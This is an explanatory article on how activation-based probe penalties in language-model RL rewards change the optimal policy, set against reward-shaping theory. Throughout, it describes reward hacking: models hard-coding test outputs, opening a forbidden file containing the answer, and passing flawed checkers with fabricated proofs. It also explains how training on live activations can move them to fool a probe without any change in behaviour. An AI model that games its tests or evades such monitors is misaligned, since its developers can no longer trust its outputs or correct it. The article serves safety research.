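# How activation-based penalty terms in the reward change what policy is optimal

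## What is an activation-based reward term, and what does "optimal" mean here?

An activation-based reward term is a part of a training reward computed from activations, the numbers a neural network produces internally. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes responses, a scoring rule gives each response a number, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. Most scoring rules use only the finished text, for example by running unit tests on code or having a grader check the answer. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups added a score taken from the model's hidden layers, usually to penalise an unwanted property such as deception or cheating. Adding any term to a reward can change which behaviour scores highest. Whether a given term does so depends on where the activations come from and on what exactly "scores highest" means.

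### Writing text as a decision process

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward. In Lambert's (2025) thermostat example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the state is the room's temperature, the action is to turn the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. The policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. The value of a policy π, written J(π), is its average return.

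Text generation fits the same framework. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) defines the state as the prompt plus the text so far, and the action as the next token (a word or piece of a word). The transition appends that token to the text. The reward usually arrives once, when a checker examines the complete response. Because the transitions are deterministic and there is no reward before the end, we can equivalently treat the whole response y as a single action given the prompt x. The policy is then π(y|x), the probability of each response to each prompt. Implementations usually set γ = 1, as Lambert notes. With γ = 0.99, the reward for a correct answer that ended at its 500th token would be reduced to less than 1% of its original value, so the discounted reward would mostly favour short responses.

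Seen this way, the value of a policy is a weighted average:

J(π) = average over prompts x of Σ_y π(y|x) r(x,y)

For each prompt, the policy's average reward cannot exceed the largest reward any response earns. It reaches that maximum exactly when the policy puts all its probability on responses that earn the largest reward, and a policy that does this for every prompt is optimal. If several responses tie for the largest reward, the policy can divide its probability among them in any proportion, so there is often more than one optimal policy. *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states that, for decision processes in general, an optimal policy always exists, there may be many, and at least one involves no randomness.

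The optimal policy is the one the reward favours, but training is not guaranteed to reach it. What a particular run produces has to be determined empirically. Clay and colleagues rewarded models for producing one particular film quotation, a task with a very simple optimal policy. Qwen2-7B, which already produced the quotation about 3.5% of the time, made no progress for about 40 training steps and then learned it. Qwen3-1.7B, which started at about 0.5%, never learned it, because rewarded responses almost never appeared in its samples.

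### Activations, probes and the penalised reward

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, and the last list determines the probability of each possible next token. The lists in between are the model's activations, written h.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a concept from activations. To build one, researchers run labelled examples, such as honest and deceptive answers, through the network, record h at some layer, and fit a predictor of the label. A linear probe multiplies each number in h by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. Such probes can be quite accurate. However, the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) warns that a successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, which does not establish that the model uses it. A penalty on a probe score therefore penalizes whatever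 the probe detects, which may or may not be what drives the behaviour.

With a score of this kind in hand, the training objective becomes

J(θ) = E[ r(x,y) − λc(h) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, x is a prompt drawn from the training set, and y is a response sampled from π_θ, the policy with those weights. E is the average over prompts and responses, and r is the task reward, which is the reward without the activation-based term. The function c maps activations to a score, such as a probe's output or the size of a hidden state. The number λ ≥ 0 sets the term's weight, and λ = 0 gives the original objective. Training runs usually also include a KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving its output probabilities away from a reference model's, and sometimes an entropy bonus, which rewards it for keeping them spread out. The formula omits both.

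In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) give a more general objective of the same form, in which the score can be a sum, a mean or a maximum over the tokens of a response. They also point out that a finite λ need not enforce the designers' requirement exactly. A large enough gain in task reward can outweigh the penalty.

The activations h in the formula can come from a frozen copy of the network or from the network being trained. In a frozen reading, a fixed copy processes the response, and the score is computed from that copy's activations. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used this method to train Gemma-3-12B-IT to correct its own false claims, running the reward probes on the base model's activations throughout. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (Wolf, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used it to train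 a model that writes practice problems. A frozen reading makes the score a function of the text alone, so the same prompt and response get the same score throughout training. In a live reading, the score comes from the network being trained, so the same response can score differently from one update to the next.

A further choice concerns how the score reaches the weights. For a live reading, the gradient of the average score, meaning the direction in weight space that raises it fastest, has two parts:

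∇E[c] = E[ c(h) ∇log π_θ(y|x) ] + E[ ∇c(h) ]

The part with log π_θ treats the score as a fixed number attached to a response and changes how often the policy produces that response. The part with ∇c(h) changes the score of the same response by moving its activations. A detached term uses only the log π_θ part, while a differentiated term uses both. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (Libon et al., 2026) gives an example of a differentiated term, with a gradient that runs through the probe into the weights. In its experiments, the probe score was the only alignment signal, and there was no task reward.

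Under a frozen reading, ∇c(h) is zero because the weights being trained are not used to compute h. Detaching a live term stops the gradient through the score but does not freeze the network that produces the activations (Fel et al.). Every update still changes that network's weights, and its activations shift as a result.

### Many weights, one policy

The objective above is a function of the weights θ, while the optimal policies described earlier are probability distributions over responses. This difference doesn't matter for an ordinary reward, which depends on the weights only through the responses they make likely. It matters for a live reading because many settings of the weights give the same policy but can produce different activations, and so different rewards.

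*The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) describes the smallest case, a network with one hidden layer. Suppose that on some input two hidden units have the values 3 and 4, and their output weights are 1 and 2. The output is 3 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 11. If we swap the two units together with all their connections, the hidden values become 4 and 3 and the output weights become 2 and 1, so the output is still 11. But a probe that reads the first unit now gives 4 instead of 3.

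Rescaling the weights can also lower the score without changing behaviour, if the hidden units are of the common ReLU type, which pass positive values through and set negative ones to zero. If we halve the weights leading into the hidden layer and double those leading out, the hidden values become 1.5 and 2, the output weights become 2 and 4, and the output is still 11. If c is the length of the hidden vector, the score falls from 5 to 2.5 on every input of this kind.

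Large language models can also have different weights but the same policy. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) lists several ways to change the weights of a transformer, the architecture behind these models, without changing its output, such as reordering the attention heads, or transforming one of a head's weight matrices and cancelling the effect in another. Under a frozen reading, two networks with the same policy always earn the same reward, so "the optimal policy" keeps its usual meaning. Their rewards may differ under a live reading, in which case a policy has no single value until we specify the weights that implement it.

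### Task reward and intended reward

The training reward r may be a poor measure of r*, the reward the designers intend. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) gives a clear example from programming, in which a test harness supplies r during training and r* is the score on a better test suite that is not used in training. Researchers call it reward hacking when optimisation raises r at the expense of r*.

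Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. A pair of reward functions is hackable if there are two policies that the functions rank in opposite order. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner, but the reward counts only the attic. Cleaning the attic alone then earns more reward than cleaning the other two rooms (1 against 0), although the owner would rather have the two rooms cleaned (2 against 1). Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if both rank policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

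A policy is optimal if no other policy earns more reward, so several policies can be optimal at once. In the robot example, the four cleaning plans that include the attic tie for the highest task reward, though they are worth 1, 2, 2 and 3 to the owner. The reward does not distinguish the plan the owner wants from the other three. Fel and colleagues describe the same situation in programming, where solving the problem and reading the unit tests may earn equal reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from mathematics, where a flawed checker can give a valid proof and a fabricated one the same score.

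Designers turn to activations mainly because cheating can satisfy a task reward, and two responses that look equally good on the page may come with different activations. Some evidence suggests that activations hold information a model's own words leave out. Prasad and colleagues had Gemma produce 256 attempted corrections for each false claim, then chose among them either by probe score or by asking Gemma to grade its own attempts in text. Selection by probe did better by nearly 15 percentage points. Cost is another motive. In the same project, computing the rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,818 with probes, against an estimated $344,064 with a large commercial model that searched the web to check each claim.

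### Two questions about the optimum

Discussions of added reward terms often confuse whether the term preserves the optimum of the task reward with whether it makes the intended policy optimal. Designers who add a deception probe to a reward care about the second question, but the theory of reward shaping, including its best-known method, potential-based shaping, mostly addresses the first.

A small example shows how much they differ. Suppose a programming prompt has three possible responses: an honest program that fails a few difficult tests, a program that hardcodes the expected test outputs, and a reply that gives up. The score c comes from a frozen reading, so each response has a fixed score.

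| | Honest program | Hard-coded outputs | Giving up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended reward r* | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Task reward r | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Score c | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| r − λc at λ = 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0 |
| r − λc at λ = 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0 |
| r − λc at λ = 10 | −0.1 | −7.0 | 0 |

At λ = 0.1, the term preserves the task optimum, which is the cheat. Whenever the intended policy is not among the optimal policies of the task reward, a term that leaves that set unchanged cannot make the intended policy optimal. At λ = 0.5, the term moves the optimum to the honest program. But moving the optimum does not guarantee that the intended policy becomes optimal. At λ = 10, the best response is to give up, because the honest program also has a small score, and the penalty on it outweighs the reward for solving the problem.

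Suppose the honest program also passed every test and earned 1.0. Both programs, and any mixture of them, would then be optimal for the task reward. A term that preserved this set of optimal policies would keep the cheating program in it, so a useful term has to break the tie. Any positive λ below 10 does so in favor of the honest program, provided that program has the lower score. If the probe gives the cheating program the lower score instead, even a tiny λ makes it the only optimum.

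## Which additions to a reward leave the best policy unchanged?

The theory of reward shaping grew out of cases where an added reward accidentally changed which policy was optimal. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles of 20 to 50 metres radius around its starting point, because it earned reward while heading towards the goal and lost nothing on the way back.

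Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the problem with four positions in a row and a goal after the last. Each move between positions has a reward of −1, the step into the goal has a reward of 100, and there is no discounting. If the designer adds 3 for every step forward between positions, the total reward for a step back followed by a step forward rises from −2 to 1, so the agent does best by repeating those two steps forever and never reaching the goal. Klassen fixes this by assigning the values 0, 3, 6 and 9 to the four positions and 9 to the goal, then adding the change in value to the reward at every move, so that a step back subtracts the 3 that a step forward adds.

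| Route from the first position | Task reward alone | With 3 per step forward | With the change in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| One step back on the way | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| Ten steps back on the way | 77 | 116 | 86 |

The bonus for forward steps makes every detour increase the total reward. If the bonus is instead the change in value, every route's total is exactly 9 higher than under the task reward alone, so the straight route stays best.

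*Shaping* (Parr, 2024) gives a second example of the same fault. A football robot that earns extra reward for getting the ball may vibrate against it, repeatedly touching it, and never shoot. For the undiscounted case, Parr fixes this by making the added rewards sum to zero around every loop of states.

### The potential-based form

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the general rule. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and call it the potential. Then add to the reward of every step the quantity

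F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the state before the action and s′ the state after it. Under standard conditions, every policy that was optimal for the original reward is optimal for the new one, and the reverse is also true. The designer needs to know neither how actions change the state nor what the task rewards.

The proof is a sum in which almost everything cancels. Over three steps, with the usual discounting, the added rewards come to

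[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate potential appears in the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the two cancel. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) gives the sum over any number of steps T as γ^TΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). In a process that never ends, γ^TΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero if γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state, and the agent does not control that state.

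The same argument applies from any state onwards. Let Q(s,a) be the average return from taking action a in state s and following some policy afterwards, and let Q′(s,a) be the same average with F included. Every route that starts in s collects an extra −Φ(s), whatever chance events happen along it, and so

Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s)

The subtracted number depends on the state but not on the action, so if one action was better than another by 0.3 before, it is still better by 0.3. As Klassen points out, the identity holds for every policy, so a nearly optimal policy stays exactly as close to optimal as it was.

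### What a safe term can still do

When a term leaves the best policy unchanged, its purpose is to help the agent find that policy. The ideal potential is the optimal value V\*(s), the best average return available from s. It makes the shaped value of the best action in each state zero and that of every worse action negative, so the agent can recognise a good move without looking further ahead. Designers rarely know V\*, but they can estimate it. Klassen describes a test of this idea on a grid where each step gives a reward of −1 and an attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8. The potential was minus the estimated number of steps remaining, calculated as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

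*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that adding such a term has the same effect on Q-learning as changing the initial Q-values. Q-learning keeps a table of estimated Q-values and, after each step, moves one entry towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The proof compares a learner that receives the shaping reward F and starts from a table Q₀ with one that receives no shaping and starts from Q₀(s,a) + Φ(s). Given the same experiences, both compute the same correction at every step, because the potentials that enter the first learner's update through F enter the second learner's through its table.

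The two tables therefore always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Most rules for choosing actions, including taking the one with the highest estimate, depend only on differences between the actions' estimates, so the two learners also behave alike. Potential-based shaping has the same effect as starting with different initial estimates. Wiewiora extends the result to related methods that learn value estimates. Methods that adjust a language model's response probabilities directly have no such table, and the proof does not cover them.

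Potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but an agent's initial value estimates can greatly affect whether it reaches that policy in practice. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, gave an agent on a 25-by-25 grid the ideal potential V\*. The agent learned the route quickly when its value table started at zero everywhere, but it had not converged after 100,000 training steps when the table started at 1 or at −1.

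### Why no other form is always safe

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that only potential-based additions are safe for every transition law (the rule by which actions change the state) and every task reward. The course notes *Inverse RL* state that for any other addition, there is some transition law and some task reward for which no policy that is optimal for the new reward is optimal for the old one.

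An addition that is not potential-based can still leave the best policy unchanged in a particular task. The probe penalty in the earlier programming example was not potential-based, but the hard-coded program remained the best response at λ = 0.1.

The counterexample behind the converse takes two steps, sketched here from the proofs of Jenner and colleagues. Suppose first that all endless routes from the same state collect the same discounted total of F. We can then define Φ(s) as minus the total from s. That total is the F of the first step plus γ times the total from s′, so −Φ(s) = F − γΦ(s′). Rearranging gives F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), the potential-based form. So if F does not have that form, some state has two routes with different totals, say 5 and 3.

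We can now construct an environment in which the agent chooses between those two routes, and a task that pays 0 on the first and 1 on the second. The task reward alone favours the second route. With F added, the first route earns 5 and the second earns 4, so the best choice changes. However, the two routes might require the same action in the same state to lead to two different places. Jenner and colleagues avoid this by using a different action in one of the routes. This works because they first show that a safe F must give the same value to any two actions that lead from the same state to the same next state.

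Jenner and colleagues proved that the converse often still holds when the designer has partial knowledge of which transitions are possible. The original proof allows any state to follow any other, but the designer of a robot that moves across a grid knows that it cannot jump from one corner to the opposite one. Even with such knowledge, potential-based terms with a bounded potential remain the only safe ones, provided that wherever two different next states are possible, the agent might be able to choose between them by taking different actions.

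Knowing the task itself makes it possible to identify more additions that leave the best policy unchanged. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) characterises the full set of reward transformations that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. Some of these transformations could change the optimal policies of other tasks. For example, a penalty on an action that no optimal policy ever takes is safe because it leaves the return of every optimal policy unchanged and can only lower the returns of the others.

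### When an episode ends

In the proof above, the leftover term γ^TΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as the process continues forever. If the process stops after T steps, the term remains, and the final state s_T usually depends on the agent's actions. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) illustrates the consequence with three states. From a starting state with potential 0, one action ends the episode in state g₁ and earns nothing, while the other ends it in g₂ and earns 100. The potential is 1000 at g₁ and 10 at g₂.

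| | End in g₁ | End in g₂ | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 0 | 100 | g₂ |
| With shaping, γ = 0.1 | 100 | 101 | g₂ |
| With shaping, γ = 0.9 | 900 | 109 | g₁ |
| With shaping, γ = 1 | 1000 | 110 | g₁ |
| With shaping and Φ = 0 at both ends | 0 | 100 | g₂ |

The best action switches when 1000γ exceeds 100 + 10γ, that is, when γ is above 10/99, or about 0.101. The added reward has the potential-based form throughout, but it still changes the best action because the episode ends before the agent loses the potential it gained by entering g₁.

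For the best policy to stay unchanged, the leftover must therefore not depend on the agent's actions. Designers usually ensure this by setting Φ to zero wherever an episode ends. Grześ stresses that this includes states where training cuts an episode short after a fixed number of steps. The same state can keep its ordinary potential in episodes that continue past it. For a language model, the rule would apply both to a response that ends naturally and to one that reaches the length limit.

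Giving no shaping reward on the last step doesn't work either, because the total still includes the potential of the second-to-last state, which the agent can also choose. Grześ had proposed this alternative in earlier work and explains in the 2017 paper why it fails.

A potential with the same nonzero value at every end state leaves the best policy unchanged when there is no discounting. Klassen's goal with the value 9 is an example. With discounting, a shared end value C adds γ^T C to the return, which depends on the episode's length T. The agent then gains by finishing early if C is positive and by delaying if C is negative.

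Even adding a constant to the reward at every step can break the condition. Müller and Kudenko note that adding c to each reward is the same as using the constant potential c/(γ − 1), which is not zero at the end of an episode. In text generation, this creates a preference about length. If a complete answer of 100 tokens earns 1.0 and a partial answer of 50 tokens earns 0.8, a penalty of 0.005 per token reduces them to 0.5 and 0.55, so the partial answer scores higher. A probe that gave the same score to every token of every response would have the same effect if the designers summed its scores, but no effect if they averaged them over the response.

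The terminal condition also matters when several agents learn together. The addition to the reward must then preserve the set of Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies from which no agent gains by changing only its own policy. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) proves both halves of the theorem for general-sum stochastic games, with a potential of zero at every terminal state. Without that condition, the addition can create a new equilibrium. Grześ gives an example in a two-player game whose possible outcomes are worth 10, −10 and 9, where a large enough potential on the −10 outcome makes it an equilibrium. At γ = 1, for instance, a potential of 30 makes that outcome worth 20 to the players, more than either alternative.

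### Potentials that change over time

Designers often want to revise the potential during training, for example because their estimate of V\* has improved. Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the classical guarantee assumes a fixed potential, whereas in current systems both the learner and the signals that guide it keep changing.

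Devlin and Kudenko extended the guarantee to changing potentials in 2012. In the form that Jenner and colleagues give, the added reward at step t is

γΦ(s_{t+1}, t+1) − Φ(s_t, t)

Each state's potential must be evaluated when the agent arrives there, and the same value must be used both as the gain for arriving and as the loss for leaving. The intermediate terms then cancel as before, leaving γ^TΦ(s_T, T) − Φ(s₀, 0). The course notes *Reward Shaping* give the same rule for episodes of fixed length.

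Suppose instead that the designer recomputes both potentials with the newest version of Φ at every step. An agent can reach the end through state A or state B, with no discounting and a potential of 0 at the start and the end. The task pays 1 for going through A and 0 for going through B. Both states have potential 2 when the agent arrives, but an update then raises A's to 5. The route through A gains 2 on arrival and loses 5 on departure, for a total of 1 + 2 − 5 = −2. The route through B totals 0 + 2 − 2 = 0, so the agent now prefers B. If the designer had subtracted the original 2 on leaving A, the totals would have been 1 and 0, the same as the task rewards.

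If the potential changes during learning, the best policy is still guaranteed to stay the same, but Wiewiora's equivalence no longer holds, as Müller and Kudenko point out. No single set of initial guesses can reproduce the effect of a changing potential. A potential computed from the activations of the network being trained adds a further difficulty, because the weights that training selects also determine the potential.

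Some versions let the potential depend on actions as well as states. Jenner and colleagues derive one of these from the same cancelling sum, but they must hold the entire first and last transitions fixed, whereas the ordinary form requires fixing only the first and last states. Otherwise the terms that don't cancel still include the first action and can affect which action is best. If we treat a language model's whole response as a single action, that response is the first action, so we can't hold it fixed while comparing responses.

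### A model that writes one response

For a language model, the starting state s₀ is the prompt x. If γ = 1, as is usual, and the potential is zero once the response is complete, the added rewards sum to −Φ(x) for every response to that prompt.

The three responses from the earlier programming example illustrate this numerically. Suppose the potential is 0.5 after the prompt and takes a different value halfway through each response, perhaps because a frozen copy of the network detects more or less honesty in the text so far.

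| | Honest program | Hard-coded outputs | Giving up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Potential halfway | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Added in the first half | +0.2 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Added in the second half | −0.7 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Total added | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| New reward | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The hard-coded program loses reward while the model writes its first half, but it loses less than the honest program in the second half. The differences cancel exactly, so the term does not deter hard-coding. Many training methods for language models also subtract the average reward of other responses to the same prompt. If the designers add the whole term at the end of the response, this subtraction also removes the −0.5, and the term has no effect even on learning.

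A term computed from the text alone is safe for every task reward only if it adds the same total to every response to a given prompt. Suppose a term adds 0.3 to one response and 0.1 to another, and a task gives both responses the same reward and every other response a much lower one. The two responses are tied for best under the task reward, and the term breaks the tie. Knowing exactly how text evolves therefore doesn't give us a wider choice of these terms than the general converse allows.

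Any term that adds the same total over every response also has the potential-based form. We can define Φ(s), where s is the text so far, as minus the amount the term will add before the response ends. This amount depends only on s, because s fixes what the term has already added and the total is constant. A token that changes the text from s to s′ therefore adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s), and Φ is zero at the end of the response.

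A designer can turn the same formula into a deterrent by dropping the terminal condition, which sets the potential of the finished response to zero. With Φ = −λc, where c is a probe score, the model loses reward when the score rises as it writes and regains it when the score falls. These changes add up to −λ(c(x,y) − c(x)), where c(x) is the score on the prompt alone. The total is an ordinary penalty on the finished response plus λc(x), which is constant for a given prompt. With λ = 0.5, a prompt score of 0.2 and the earlier response scores of 0.1, 0.8 and 0, the three rewards become 0.95, 0.70 and 0.10. Each is 0.1 higher than under the plain penalty at the same λ, so the honest program still has the highest reward, by the same 0.25. The deterrent effect comes entirely from the potential at the end, which the safety theorem requires the designer to remove.

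### Preserving against deterring

Jenner and colleagues generalize this conflict by proving that an added reward is safe for every task exactly when all policies are optimal under that added reward alone. One direction follows almost immediately. The possible tasks include one whose reward is always zero, so every policy is optimal for it. A safe addition must keep all those policies optimal, so it cannot favour any policy over another.

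An activation-based penalty is meant to make some responses worth less than others. No penalty can both deter a response at the optimum and leave the best policy unchanged for every task. Methods that convert an arbitrary term into one that leaves the best policy unchanged have the same limit, because they remove the deterrent to the extent that they restore this guarantee.

A deterrent can still be sensible despite this result, because designers care about the tasks they train on, not every conceivable task. But the penalty will reverse some of the task reward's rankings, and the designers need those reversals to be the right ones. When each response has a fixed score, the penalty reverses the order of two responses whenever the one with the higher score leads on task reward by less than λ times the difference in scores. With scores of 0.8 and 0.1 and λ = 0.5, the threshold is 0.35. The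 hard-coded program led the honest one by 0.1, so the penalty put the honest one first.

Now suppose a user asks for a scene in which a confidence trickster fools a victim. A convincing version scores 0.9 on the grader and 0.8 on the deception probe, since the probe reacts to the trickster's lines. A flat version scores 0.7 and 0.1. After the penalty, the rewards are 0.50 and 0.65, so the model gets more reward for writing the worse scene. The convincing version's lead of 0.2 on the grader is below 0.35, the same threshold that ruled out the cheating program.

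Ng and colleagues qualified their converse by saying that other forms may mislead "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP" (the kind of decision process described earlier). A useful penalty depends on such assumptions. For the penalty to keep the good response optimal in the trickster example and rule out the cheating program, the good response's lead on task reward must exceed λ times its excess probe score, and the cheating program's lead must be less than λ times its own excess. The excess is 0.7 in both cases, so λ must lie between 0.1/0.7 and 0.2/0.7, or roughly 0.14 and 0.29. If the cheating program had led by 0.3 instead of 0.1, no value of λ would have worked for both prompts.

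## What happens when the activations come from a frozen copy of the model?

When the activations come from a frozen copy of the model, each prompt x and response y has a fixed score c(x,y), so the penalised reward r(x,y) − λc(x,y) is an ordinary reward that depends only on the prompt and response. In *Drop the Act* (2026), for example, a probe estimates the probability that a model wrote each reasoning step only for show, and the score is the average of these probabilities. Replacing the frozen copy with a table of the same scores would not change training.

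With a frozen copy, the shaping theorem applies directly. A useful probe score fails the theorem's condition because it differs between responses to the same prompt. Re-encoding, which changes the trained model's activations but not its policy, does not change the reward. Wolf and colleagues write that under their method, the policy "cannot improve its reward by shifting the activations the probe reads".

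The activations can also come from a different model than the one being trained. Wolf and colleagues used a probe on Qwen3.5-4B to train Mistral-7B-Instruct, a model from a different developer, to write coding problems. In 30 steps, the share of Mistral's problems with the intended difficulty rose from 5.2% to 9.6%. Fel and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model with scores from the activations of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model.

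In some training pipelines, the penalty depends on more than the prompt and the response. Fel and colleagues measured each response's score relative to the others in its group of 32, so the same text could receive different penalties in different groups. They also scaled the penalty by the spread of task rewards in the group, which removed it whenever all 32 responses received the same task reward. Re-encoding still doesn't increase the reward under such a scheme, but the theory of a fixed reward holds only approximately.

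### Three responses to one prompt

Suppose a programming prompt has three possible responses. A is a plain honest program. B is a better honest program, but its comments discuss the test files at length, and a probe for cheating gives it a high score. H is a program that cheats.

| | A | B | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended reward r* | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Task reward r | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Score c | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
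| r − λc at λ = 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.10 |
| r − λc at λ = 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| r − λc at λ = 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

H earns more than A when 1.2 − 0.5λ is greater than 1.0 − 0.1λ, that is, when λ is below 0.5. Above 0.5, A earns more. At exactly 0.5 the two tie, and an optimal policy can mix them in any proportion, so its average intended reward could be anything from 0 to 1.0.

The designers want response B, but it is never optimal. H has a higher task reward and a lower score, so its penalized reward exceeds B's by 0.1 + 0.1λ, a gap that grows with λ. The penalty can remove the cheat, but the best policy it can produce earns an intended reward of 1.0 when 1.1 was available. Designers may well accept that loss, though it would be harder to accept if B were the only response that solved the problem.

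### The threshold for λ

Call the intended response G and any rival y. G earns more than y when

r_G − λc_G > r_y − λc_y

which rearranges to

λ(c_y − c_G) > r_y − r_G

If the rival has the higher score, we can divide by the difference in scores, which gives a minimum for λ:

λ > (r_y − r_G) / (c_y − c_G)

If the rival has the lower score, the difference is negative and dividing by it reverses the inequality. This gives a maximum:

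λ < (r_G − r_y) / (c_G − c_y)

If two responses have equal scores, λ makes no difference and the one with the higher task reward wins. A response G is the only optimal one when λ is above every minimum and below every maximum set by the other responses. A beats H when λ is above 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 and beats B when λ is above 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so A is optimal when λ is above 0.5. B beats H only when λ is below −0.1/0.1 = −1, which would mean rewarding the model for a high cheating score.

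Even a small penalty weight λ can make honesty optimal when an honest response earns as much reward as cheating. Fel and colleagues used a puzzle in which a model combines numbers to reach a target. The model could cheat by opening a forbidden file that contained the target, or it could learn that the target was always the lowest number in a range given in the prompt. Both methods could earn the full reward, so in principle any positive λ would make honest solving optimal. Without a penalty, the share of responses that opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. With a penalty from the frozen 35-billion-parameter model, the trained model almost stopped opening the file and solved at least 96% of puzzles honestly. It also rarely cheated on chess puzzles, which it had not trained on.

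### Which errors in the score matter?

A score that ranks every honest response below every cheat can still fail. Suppose a better probe gives B a score of 0.4, so that A, B and H score 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. The probe now separates honest responses from cheats perfectly. But B beats H only if λ is above 0.1/0.1 = 1, and beats A only if λ is below 0.1/0.3, or about 0.33, so B can't win at any λ. B can win only if its score is below 0.3. At a score of 0.2, for example, it wins for any λ between 0.33 and 1.

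The designers could instead penalize only scores above a cutoff, by a fixed amount. With a cutoff of 0.45 and the scores 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, only H is penalized, and B is optimal for every λ above 0.1. But the cutoff has to fall between 0.4 and 0.5, and on a real prompt nobody knows in advance where the corresponding gap is.

If B's score is 0.2 and λ is 0.5, the three penalised rewards are 0.95, 1.00 and 0.95, and B stays best as long as the probe's scores are all within 0.05 of the right values. If the probe overestimates B's score by e and underestimates a rival's by e, B loses 0.5e and the rival gains 0.5e, so B's lead of 0.05 shrinks by e. No other λ allows larger errors, because H gains on B when λ is smaller and A gains on B when it is larger.

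The probe has to be this accurate only on the intended response and the few others that come close to it or beat it on task reward. A reply that gives up and earns 0 can't be optimal at λ = 0.5 with any score between 0 and 1, so scoring it wrongly doesn't change which response is optimal. A probe's accuracy on held-out examples is an average over typical responses and may be a poor guide to its accuracy on these few. Training the policy also searches for new high-reward responses, which the probe's training examples may not include.

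A score can be informative on average and still be a poor guide to the best option, as a small robotics experiment shows. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* examined features inside Octo-Base, a model that controls a simulated robot, and found some associated with success. Choosing the candidate actions with the highest feature score raised the score well above that of random choices, but the robot completed its task in only one of four test episodes, the same as with random choices. The unmodified model completed all four. Four episodes are very little evidence, and the experiment involved no training.

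Training with an inaccurate probe can still improve a policy for a while. The probes of Wolf and colleagues had balanced accuracies of 59% to 66%, where guessing gives 50%, but training with one of them raised the share of coding problems at the intended difficulty from 10.1% to 20.0%. When the reward came from running the solver during training, the share reached only 14.0%, after more than twice as many solver attempts. The gains seemed to depend less on a probe's accuracy than on how much its reward varied among the base model's outputs, since a nearly constant reward provides little training signal.

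Along with this improvement, the problems became less varied. About 74% were now about sorting order, whereas the most common topic before training made up 32%. Some narrowing is expected, because an optimal policy for a fixed reward puts all its probability on the highest-scoring texts. For a different solver, using the lower of two probes' scores reduced the most common topic's share from 67% to 54%, but also reduced the share of useful problems from 12.6% to 9.8%.

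### Features as Rewards

In *Features as Rewards* (February 2026), Prasad and colleagues trained Gemma to correct its own false claims, using activations from a frozen copy of the model. Gemma first writes a long factual answer. One probe locates the checkable claims, and another estimates the probability that each is false. If that probability reaches 0.7, Gemma receives the claim in a separate context and chooses whether to maintain, correct or retract it, then writes a short continuation. Two more probes estimate whether the correction or retraction succeeds.

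Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the probes' training labels by searching the web to check about five million claims, of which 23% were false. It also graded Gemma's attempts to repair the false claims. Only 15% of the corrections fixed the error, while 69% of the retractions withdrew the right claim.

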